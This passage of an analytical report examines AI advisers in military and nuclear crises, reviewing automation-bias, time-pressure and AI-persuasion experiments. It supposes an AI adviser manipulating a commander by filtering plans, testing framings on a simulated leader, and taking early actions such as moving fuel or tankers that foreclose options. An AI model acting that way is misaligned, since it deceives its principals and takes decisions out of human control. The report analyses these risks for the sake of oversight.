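Greater accuracy would not necessarily remove the need for the check. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, note that AI could reduce both false alarms, which Cold War warning systems did produce, and missed attacks. But suppose, using invented figures, that a real attack comes on one day in 100,000 and that the present system never misses one but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. About 1% of its alarms are then real. An AI that made false alarms a hundred times rarer would be a large benefit, but each alarm would still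 be as likely to be false as real, and no president should act on those odds without a check. The real chance of attack is unknown, but the lower it is, the more accurate a system has to be before anyone can trust a single alarm.

Some officers who want AI for its speed also want a human to check its data. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told a panel covered by TWZ that speed was probably the most critical thing AI offered. He also said a human had to stay in the loop to make sure the data was right, because corrupted data would produce unreliable output. That check will use up some of the time AI saves.

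Cotton's own example is much stronger, because it concerns planning. Suppose a president has three hours and his staff needs two to prepare options. An AI that prepares them in two minutes saves 118 minutes, and even if checking its work takes an extra half-hour, he has 88 more minutes to think. Shanahan, a retired American general who once led the Pentagon's best-known AI project, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders would have only minutes in some nuclear scenarios but days or weeks in others. Fast staff work frees the most time in the longer scenarios, where preparation would otherwise take up much of the time available. When a missile is already in the air, there is less preparation to cut, and checking matters most.

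Even in a slow crisis, the president gets the 88 minutes only if nobody moves the deadline earlier. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, approves of AI tools that condense complicated information so that people can think. But he expects advocates of speed to win most arguments inside the military, because its performance measures reward momentum and not deliberation.

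AI might help more by giving leaders more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues list detecting launch preparations among the uses of AI that nuclear states have not ruled out. An AI that detected unusual activity at a missile base six hours before a launch would give leaders hours more, while faster processing of radar data adds minutes at most. But the earlier warning would be less certain, because the activity might be an exercise.

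### Control through selection

When an adviser generates 300 plans and shows a general three, she can choose freely among those three, but the adviser has already ruled out the other 99%. At two minutes a plan, she would need almost ten hours to check the 297 she wasn't shown.

How much control the leader loses depends on how the adviser chose the three plans. If it drew them at random, the plan she would have liked best would be among them one time in a hundred. If it ranked plans exactly as she would, her favourite would always be among them, and she would lose nothing by ignoring the rest. A real adviser falls somewhere in between, and she can't tell where by studying the three plans.

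Human staffs also show commanders only a few plans. A US Army commander who is very short of time may tell the staff to develop just one, but she then knows why she is looking at only one. Staffs can also steer a choice by presenting the plan they prefer alongside bad ones. An AI adviser trained on which plans commanders accepted could learn to do this without anyone intending it, if commanders had tended to accept a plan when it appeared beside two bad ones.

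Talbert uses the term "triage trap" for the loss of options before they reach a commander. He distinguishes it from automation bias, in which the commander can at least see the alternatives. Scepticism helps with automation bias, but a commander shown three plans can doubt all of them and still not think of a fourth that was left out. She can ask for another plan, but only if she suspects that something is missing.

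Talbert took part in a training exercise that shows how hard this can be to notice. An AI was monitoring a hotel's cameras for a man who left by a side door with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. The AI gave that camera's pictures a low priority and promoted stronger matches from elsewhere. Analysts realised what had happened only when another sensor suggested he had gone, and one of them rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. Without that sensor, they would have had no reason to look at the footage again. Talbert offers the story as an illustration, not as proof.

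A filter can also carry out a decision the leader has already made. If the general told the adviser to drop every plan that would reach the port after Thursday, she still controls what it drops. Suppose instead that the software had learned from old exercises to drop plans that depend on borrowing an ally's ships, because allies had been slow to answer. A minister might have got an answer with one telephone call, but neither the minister nor the general would know the plan had existed.

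### Control through framing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a somewhat different outcome. The decision-maker can't verify the advice but knows which way the adviser leans. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth falls into. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof and confirmed the result.

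In a simple version, the risk of using the ferry is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the adviser wants the general to act as if it were five points higher than it is. If she took exact figures at face value, the adviser would do best by adding five points. She knows that and would subtract them, so the adviser would have to add more, and exact figures would soon carry no information. Broad categories can still be informative, because reporting a higher category would raise her estimate by more than the adviser wants. In this version, the most detailed report she can believe has three levels: roughly 0 to 13, 13 to 47, and 47 to 100. If the adviser wants her to act as if the risk were 25 or more points higher than it is, she can learn nothing from the report. An AI adviser trained to be cautious might report "37% risk" when the general should read it only as "moderate", but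 she would need to know about the caution to read it that way.

An adviser can steer a decision even if it must tell the truth. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must report the full result of any investigation but can decide how to investigate. Out of 100 defendants, the test that serves him best comes out positive for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the test works, and a positive result means an even chance of guilt, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

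The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right 70 times out of 100. With the prosecutor's test, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which also makes 70. A commander could be in the same position if her adviser chose which simulations of the ferry crossing to run and reported every result honestly. With enough time, she could ask for a different simulation, in bad weather or under fire, but when time is short she has to decide on the evidence the adviser chose to produce.

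Kamenica and Gentzkow found that this kind of persuasion works when the receiver wouldn't already do what the sender wants and when a slight change in her beliefs wouldn't change her action. Closer aims between sender and receiver make advice more informative in Crawford and Sobel's model, but in Kamenica and Gentzkow's they can reduce how much information the sender conveys. A leader therefore can't assume that a better-aligned adviser will always tell her more. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes versions of the persuasion model in which the sender also uses timing, holding information back until the receiver's beliefs reach a chosen point.

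An adviser can influence a leader through wording as well as evidence. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to the judge-and-prosecutor model. A framing, such as an advertising slogan, changes what the receiver believes before any evidence arrives. The paper uses language models to search for framings and predict how the receiver will respond to each. It tries this on an advertising problem, not on decisions by military or political leaders.

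A fast adviser can try many framings in the time a human aide takes to think of a few. If each framing independently has a 0.2 chance of winning the general's approval, the chance that at least one of *k* framings would work is 1 − 0.8ᵏ. That comes to 49% with three framings and 99% with 20. The adviser could try all 20 on a simulation of the general and show her only one that worked.

The 99% figure depends on assumptions that may well fail, including that the framings are independent. If the general objects to the ferry because of the refugees in the terminal, every description of the plan may fail for the same reason. If no framing would work in half of all cases, and each had a 0.4 chance in the other half, the average chance per framing would still be 0.2, but 20 framings would succeed only about 50% of the time.

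The adviser also needs an accurate model of the leader. If its simulation of her were useless, it would be picking a framing at random, and its chance of success would stay at 20% however many it tried. Dütting and colleagues proved that when the sender can't change the evidence, even a slight error in predicting the receiver's beliefs can change the result greatly. The prosecutor's test has the same weakness, because a judge who needed a 51% chance of guilt would convict nobody. A sender who can adjust the evidence and the wording together copes better with such errors, and an AI adviser that writes the briefing and also runs the simulations can adjust both.

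Finally, the calculation assumes an adviser that seeks approval. It could do so without a secret aim, because developers might train it on which recommendations users accepted, or a headquarters might judge it by its acceptance rate. An adviser trained only to predict outcomes would have no such reason to search for wording that wins approval. Researchers have measured how well AI persuades people, but mostly on members of the public, who don't have a chief of staff to object.

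### Control through early action

Selection and framing affect what a leader sees and believes. An adviser that can also act may change the situation itself. Suppose the inland road would get the general's brigade to the port two hours sooner than the ferry. While she reads, an AI agent sends the fuel trucks to the ferry, and recalling them would delay an inland march by five hours. The ferry is now three hours faster. If she chooses the ferry, she has reasoned correctly, but the agent's action has decided the outcome.

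More generally, if a leader prefers one plan by a margin *m*, and preparations for another plan make the first worse by *c*, she should switch once *c* is greater than *m*. Several small steps can add up to this. An agent might send the fuel, book the ferry crew and reassign the engineers, staying within its limits each time but adding an hour to the inland plan with each step. The third step would reverse the general's two-hour preference, although nobody would have thought any of the three important enough to ask her about. Early action also gives each plan its own deadline. If the fuel has to leave for the inland road by noon, she can't choose that plan after noon, even if she still has time to decide about the ferry.

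Armies have good reason to prepare early. Human staffs send out warning orders so that units can get ready while planning continues, and a commander who fuelled no trucks until she had decided would lose hours. Sending fuel to both routes would keep both plans open but require some extra driving. Preparation takes the choice away from her when it makes the other plans harder to carry out and would take longer to undo than the time she has left.

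Some steps are easy to reverse physically but still change the choice because an adversary can see and react to them. Suppose a prime minister is deciding whether to answer a blockade with a convoy, and an AI agent moves two tankers closer to a naval base in case they are needed. The blockading state sees the tankers on satellite images and puts its own ships on alert. The adviser then reports the alert as new evidence that the adversary is preparing to fight, which strengthens the case for the convoy. Recalling the tankers may not end the alert, and the adversary may take the recall for a trick or a sign of weakness.

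With nuclear weapons, gathering information may be enough to provoke such a reaction. Shanahan warns that AI able to track mobile missile launchers and submerged submarines could make a state doubt that its forces would survive a first strike. In a crisis, that state would have more reason to launch before it lost them. An agent that sent more drones to look for launchers, to better inform its own leader, could therefore leave both leaders less time to decide.

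American law mostly addresses the final step. Hays (2026) reports in *On the Precipice* that the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year states that AI should not compromise the principle "requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. An agent that moves a drone or a tanker beforehand isn't executing any such decision. Shanahan wants people to set clear limits on what agents may do, but he expects enforcing a ban on particular actions to be far harder than directing an agent towards a task. The person who writes those limits may also not recognise which actions matter. For example, an agent's routine question to an ally's port about free berths could reveal which way a prime minister is leaning before the cabinet has met.

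## Laboratory experiments on time pressure, machine advice and persuasion

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher decides when the machine will be wrong and can count how often people notice, whereas in a real crisis nobody can say at the time whether an adviser's recommendation is wrong. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1990s, first with students at simulated controls and later with online volunteers and a few professionals.

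Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared how people performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map, and they had ten seconds to react when a gauge went into the red. For half of them, a computer announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always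 right and the computer wasn't.

Even so, the students with the computer responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the computer handled properly and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the computer's net benefit would disappear if it failed on about one event in five. But that calculation treats all events as equally important, and for a general, well-planned fuel deliveries can't make up for an adviser overlooking refugees in a ferry terminal.

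Distrusting the computer also didn't stop the students from following most of its wrong instructions. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concluded that people grow complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. It found this in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't fix it.

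### What a deadline changes

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) directly varied how long people had to decide. They showed 47 online workers facts about students, such as past failures and hours of study, along with an AI's prediction, and asked them to predict whether each student would pass or fail a class. Each worker had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, depending on the block of the experiment. The researchers told workers the AI was 85% accurate, then secretly reversed eight of its correct predictions. Workers rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The researchers attribute this difference to anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see, adjust away from it, and stop too soon if time is short.

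The results for extra time were less encouraging in their second experiment, which had 479 workers. One group got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. When a low-confidence prediction was wrong, these workers got the right answer 37.5% of the time, hardly better than the 36.4% of a group that always had about 18 seconds. A third group, which had the same 25 seconds and also saw a label with the AI's confidence, got 43.8% right. Workers who never saw the AI's prediction got 61.8% of the same cases right in 25 seconds, so the extra time and the label did not fully offset the harm from seeing wrong advice.

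Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, got what looks like the opposite result. Their participants solved spatial puzzles and estimated quantities, answering on their own before they saw the AI's suggestion. Giving them more time to consider the suggestion made them more likely to follow it.

Both results make sense if people in a hurry keep whichever answer they had first. Rastogi's workers saw the machine's answer at the start, while Cao's participants started with their own. If this explanation is right, time pressure could make a general too trusting or too stubborn, depending on whether she had a plan in mind before the adviser showed her one.

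Cao's result suggests that the link between time pressure and reliance is less dependable than some researchers assume, at least when people have already committed themselves. *Offloading Score* (2026), for example, uses the link to check a new measure of how much people depend on AI. Forty participants built web applications with any AI tools they liked, half in one hour and half in four, and the measure was expected to give the one-hour group higher scores.

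### The pathology experiment

Few of these experiments use people who do the task for a living. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, recruited 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. For each of 20 tissue images, they estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate beside each image. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images.

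The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The researchers counted a case of automation bias when someone working alone had put a sample on the correct side of a threshold, the AI put it on the wrong side, and the person then followed the AI. The threshold was 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, as it occurred in 19 of 280 judgements (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. But time pressure appeared to make its effects worse, because the average error in those cases was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it.

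Both can be true because the frequency depends on whether an estimate crosses the 25% threshold, while the severity depends on how far it ends up from the truth. Suppose 15% of the cells are tumour cells, a pathologist working alone says 15%, and the AI says 60%. Participants moved on average 48% of the way towards the AI's estimate without the countdown and 54% of the way with it, so the pathologist would answer 36.6% without the countdown and 39.3% with it. Either answer counts as one case because it is on the wrong side of 25%, but the answer given under the countdown is further from the truth. The countdown adds a case only if the estimate would otherwise have stopped just short of the threshold.

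By the same arithmetic, greater reliance can't easily explain the whole increase in severity. Moving an extra 6% of the way to the AI's score adds 2.7 points in the example, and could add no more than six even if the AI and the pathologist were 100 points apart, but the observed increase was 8.4 points. The participants may have relied on the AI much more than usual in those 19 cases, or the increase may be partly chance. Rosbach and colleagues did not test it statistically. If the cases are independent, its standard error is about six points, so an increase of that size could easily arise by chance.

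The equal frequencies are also uncertain, because with 280 judgements in each condition, the countdown could have raised the true rate by up to four percentage points without the experiment detecting it. The firmest result is the increase in reliance from 48% to 54%, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.017).

An adviser can also improve people's average accuracy while leading them to the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. Participants followed the AI across the 25% threshold 67 times, and 38 of those changes were mistakes. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which is somewhat reassuring about senior officers. However, people who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, and the AI raised confidence overall. A commander's growing confidence during a briefing is therefore poor evidence that she has checked the plan.

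### Thinking before seeing the advice

If people in a hurry keep the answer they start with, one remedy is to have them answer before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others, one that showed the advice only on request and one that made people wait for it. They called all three cognitive forcing functions. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation immediately, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

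In the main experiment of *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 online participants spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw timers, including one that recommended spending no more than 60 seconds on each alien. In the scores below, a second-best medicine earns half a mark.

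| Procedure | Timer | Seconds per puzzle | Score | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 86 | 66% | – |
| No AI | Yes | 44 | 51% | – |
| AI's advice first | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| AI's advice first | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |

Under time pressure, participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, about a third more, than those who saw the advice first. They also followed poor advice less often, 44% of the time instead of 59%. Their scores were not significantly higher, but only a small gain was possible. The AI gave poor advice on 40% of puzzles, so rejecting it 15 percentage points more often changes about six answers in 100. About half of those would have earned half a mark anyway, so the score could have risen by only about 4.5 points even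 if all six answers became perfect. The difference could still matter in a headquarters, where one of those six answers might be the most important.

Answering before seeing the advice mainly helped people who tended to follow the AI. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how often they accepted poor advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more accepting half scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. The other half scored about as well either way and worked faster with the advice first. The analysis was exploratory, but people's tendency to over-rely stayed fairly stable during the session, so an exercise might show which commanders need to be slowed down.

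An earlier experiment by the same team switched the timers on and off every five minutes for 159 participants. After people had worked against a timer, they kept working in much the same way when it was removed. If headquarters staff behave similarly, induced time pressure could keep affecting how they work after the demand for speed has ended.

Answering first can also make people ignore good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) compared X-ray readers who saw the AI's findings alongside the image with readers who recorded their own diagnosis first. According to Swaroop and colleagues, the two procedures took about the same time, but experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after working hard on their own answer. Cao's result suggests the same danger. Suppose a general commits to the inland road and then has ten seconds to look at the adviser's case for the ferry. She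 will probably stay with the road even if the adviser is right. To benefit from both opinions, she needs time to think both before and after she sees the advice.

### Persuasion by AI

Recommendations usually come with explanations, and in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) these seem to have made mistakes harder to spot. People followed an AI's predictions more often when it explained them, but much of the increase came from predictions that were wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive explanations also made people slower. Taking longer to decide therefore doesn't prove that someone checked the advice more carefully, because they may have spent the extra time reading a good argument for the wrong answer.

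*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with skilled human persuaders. Over four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. In three of the experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. The AI also raised agreement by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI increased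 the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage depended on its output rate. A debater's typical reply had 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's had 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI to about the debaters' pace and shortened its messages to about the length of theirs, it did no better than debaters who had by then practised against the AI and studied their own transcripts. At a reading speed of 238 words per minute, the AI's side of an unrestricted conversation takes about eight minutes to read, and the restricted version about a minute and a half. Because the experiment changed length and speed together, it can't show which mattered.

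Much of the effect probably came from the number of facts the AI could fit into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when restricted, and across the experimental groups, more claims went with more persuasion. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well. Participants' suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. If leaders are no better at spotting false claims, a chief of staff who cut the AI adviser's case to three checked claims would remove its errors and much of its persuasive advantage.

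*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power seen in experiments has not shown up in the real world. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested one possible reason with 3,160 people. Some participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and a third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't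 force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

### An adviser the leader sees every day

Unlike an ordinary chatbot user, a leader asks the adviser to make a case. If the general asks why the ferry is better than the inland road, she starts the kind of open conversation that moved opinions most. The decision is also new to her, and she may hold her view of the ferry less firmly than voters hold theirs on economic policy. However, she expects the adviser to argue, and she can check its claims with her chief engineer.

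When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is reassuring about an election a year away, but a general with 26 minutes to decide whether to send a brigade will have acted long before the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. The closest evidence so far is the eight-week experiment, which gives little support to the fear that a daily adviser could slowly and secretly change a leader's existing opinions. However, such an adviser would have many more chances to raise the subject than a general-purpose chatbot has.

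A daily adviser would also learn a great deal about the leader, but researchers disagree about how much that would help it persuade her. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts two experiments. In one, messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. The other, which was larger, found only small gains from personalisation. The framing model, in which an adviser tests wordings on a simulated leader, depends on these gains being large.

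An AI adviser might gain influence by making a leader less sure of her own plan and so more dependent on its next recommendation. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. The AI did not raise their confidence even when instructed to strengthen their views. In the pathology experiment, people who were less confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly more. The link between these results is only a guess, since the two experiments used very different tasks.

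Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. That distinction assumes that people have time to inspect those reasons. A leader who receives 37 claims and has one minute to act can't check them, even if the adviser believes every one.

### Stakes, expertise, staff debate and long relationships

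The participants in these experiments had little to lose. Skitka's students took part for course credit, Swaroop's participants could win a $3 bonus, and the charitable donations came out of a sum of £1. A general who could lose a company of soldiers at the ferry might check the plan much more carefully. She might also rely on the adviser more, because following its advice would be easier to defend at an inquiry. Experiments with such small stakes can't show which effect is stronger.

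Expertise in the subject seems to help. Experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). But a prime minister choosing between a convoy and negotiations is rarely an expert on naval escorts. Her skill is in judging her advisers, such as knowing which admiral exaggerates and which official stays silent when worried. None of these experiments measured that skill or tested whether it applies to AI advisers.

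Nearly all the participants also decided alone. In a headquarters, a logistics officer may know that the ferry's ramp is broken and say so before the general decides. A staff that disagrees openly could catch many of the errors that individuals missed in these experiments. But a staff whose members had all read the same AI summary before the meeting could add to the pressure to accept the plan.

Most sessions lasted less than an hour, and even the eight-week experiment was short compared with a commander's tour of duty. Over a year, a general could learn where her adviser is weak, or stop checking its plans after 200 sound ones. How much she learned would depend on feedback, which is harder to get outside a laboratory. If she sends the brigade by ferry and it arrives late, she won't know whether the inland road would have been faster.

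## Studies of cadets and officers

Soldiers train to decide quickly and to answer for their mistakes, so they might handle machine advice better than the students and online workers in most laboratory experiments. Several teams have tested cadets, trainee officers and serving personnel. Most of these tests involve identifying or striking a single target, a job for people far junior to a general directing a brigade.

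### The nine-country aircraft experiment

The main comparison between soldiers and civilians began as a survey of civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed 9,000 adults in nine countries images of aircraft and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. People could tell from the shapes of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some of the shapes obscured. In most rounds a team member then suggested an answer, and the person could keep their own or change it. The team member was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

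People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. They switched most often when the suggestion came from a well-tested human analyst, but if the team member was still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. Among people with very little background, those with slightly more switched to the AI's answer more often. Switching peaked near the average score of about 0.22 and then levelled off. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The AI's advice was right only half the time, so any reliance on it was excessive, although participants knew only how far its training had progressed.

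The effect is modest. The regression coefficients imply that the odds of switching were about 31% higher at the peak than for someone with no AI background, which would raise a 20% chance of switching to about 25%. They also put the peak at a score of 0.42, which few participants reached. A little knowledge of AI does seem to increase reliance, but the data don't show clearly how much more knowledge a person needs before reliance starts to fall.

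### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course marks. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

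They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could still see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

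The last row comes from a regression that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. Its rates are about twice as high mainly because it leaves out the rounds in which the AI was right. For example, if the AI advises a cadet in 100 rounds and is wrong in 50, a cadet who follows the wrong advice four times makes the mistake in 4% of all rounds but 8% of the rounds in which it was possible. A commander needs the second figure to know what to expect when her adviser is wrong.

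The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, don't overlap. Even at the cadets' rate of 8.3%, mistakes would add up over a campaign. If each decision were independent, someone who received eight wrong recommendations would have an even chance of following at least one.

The 44.4% almost certainly overstates how often cadets rejected good advice. The AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, or about 258. If all 229 rejections were real, the cadets' first answers were wrong in 89% of those rounds, yet the same cadets got 77% right during practice, which was easier but not by enough to explain the difference. The count must include many rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concluded that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, and far more often than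 they followed wrong advice. These counts give little support to either conclusion.

The same problem probably makes the public look better than they were. They got only 52% right in practice, about the same as chance. In many of the rounds with wrong advice, they had presumably already made the same mistake as the AI, so they couldn't switch to it.

The cadets may also have done better because they were better at recognising aircraft, as the public's poor practice scores suggest. Someone who can't tell the planes apart loses little by accepting a team member's answer, while a cadet who has recognised the wing has a reason to reject it. The gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation, although five practice rounds measure it only roughly.

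Kahn and colleagues think military training and West Point's teaching on AI may have helped the cadets, but say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI. About 14% answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the full nine-country sample. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers, and they tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people. But in the regression, neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice. If AI education protected the cadets, it did so in a way these scores didn't measure.

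The time between the surveys is another possible explanation. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into everyday use. Kahn and colleagues answer that recognising aircraft takes no knowledge of AI, and that the average person still knows little about it. The point about aircraft is reasonable, but by 2025 many people had seen a chatbot make a mistake with confidence, which could have changed how they treated advice from any AI. Repeating the test on a new sample of the public would show whether it had. The cadets were also volunteers from one course, and the 55% who didn't finish the survey may have been less careful than those who did.

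Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the team member was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence. However, the team member described as well tested was right no more often than the other. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had read, but a supplier's unsupported claim about testing might sway them just as easily.

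The experiment could not measure missed warnings, the other form of automation bias, because participants could not change their answers in rounds without a suggestion. It also does not show what more time would change, because the time limit varied together with the difficulty of the pictures and the analysis of mistakes left out the harder rounds.

Every participant also gave an answer before seeing the advice. Answering first reduced how often people followed poor recommendations in the laboratory. A general who first learns of her options from the adviser's four ranked plans doesn't have that protection, so she might follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

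### Soldiers deciding whether to shoot

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found that AI advice made no detectable difference. In 2024 they tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, who played gunners watching through a remote camera to protect a patrol. In each of 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger approached carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. In some clips, labels like those of an AI recognition system named the objects on the screen, sometimes incorrectly.

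Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often the trainees made the right decision. Correct labels could have prevented many mistakes. In the sharper version of one set of clips, the published coefficients imply that a typical trainee decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera. If that is right, trainees shot most of the people with cameras, and correctly labeling the camera did little to prevent this.

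The researchers had warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves. A general can't see the ferry crossing from her headquarters, so that preference would protect her less from a wrong report. The sample was also small, and even the most precise estimate doesn't rule out that correct labels raised the odds of a right decision to about 50% above the average.

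Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran a much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), with serving personnel. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a close copy of a real AI targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. In his own summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was largest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference.

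The team found no automation bias, and Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have too often assumed that soldiers will rubber-stamp an AI's targets. The study is good evidence that soldiers do not trust a machine more than an officer, but weaker evidence that they do not trust it too much. For example, if soldiers approved 90% of the strikes that officers propose and 80% of those that software proposes, when only 60% in each group deserved approval, they would favor the officers but still approve too many of the software's targets.

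The effect of the added detail is also hard to judge. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. But in one of the laboratory experiments, explanations mostly made people accept more wrong predictions. More approvals are an improvement only if the approved strikes should go ahead. Soldiers also need time to read the extra detail before they decide. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

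### What officers say they would trust

Most studies of the officers closest to high command are surveys. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55 years old, and the US military will choose future generals and admirals from this group.

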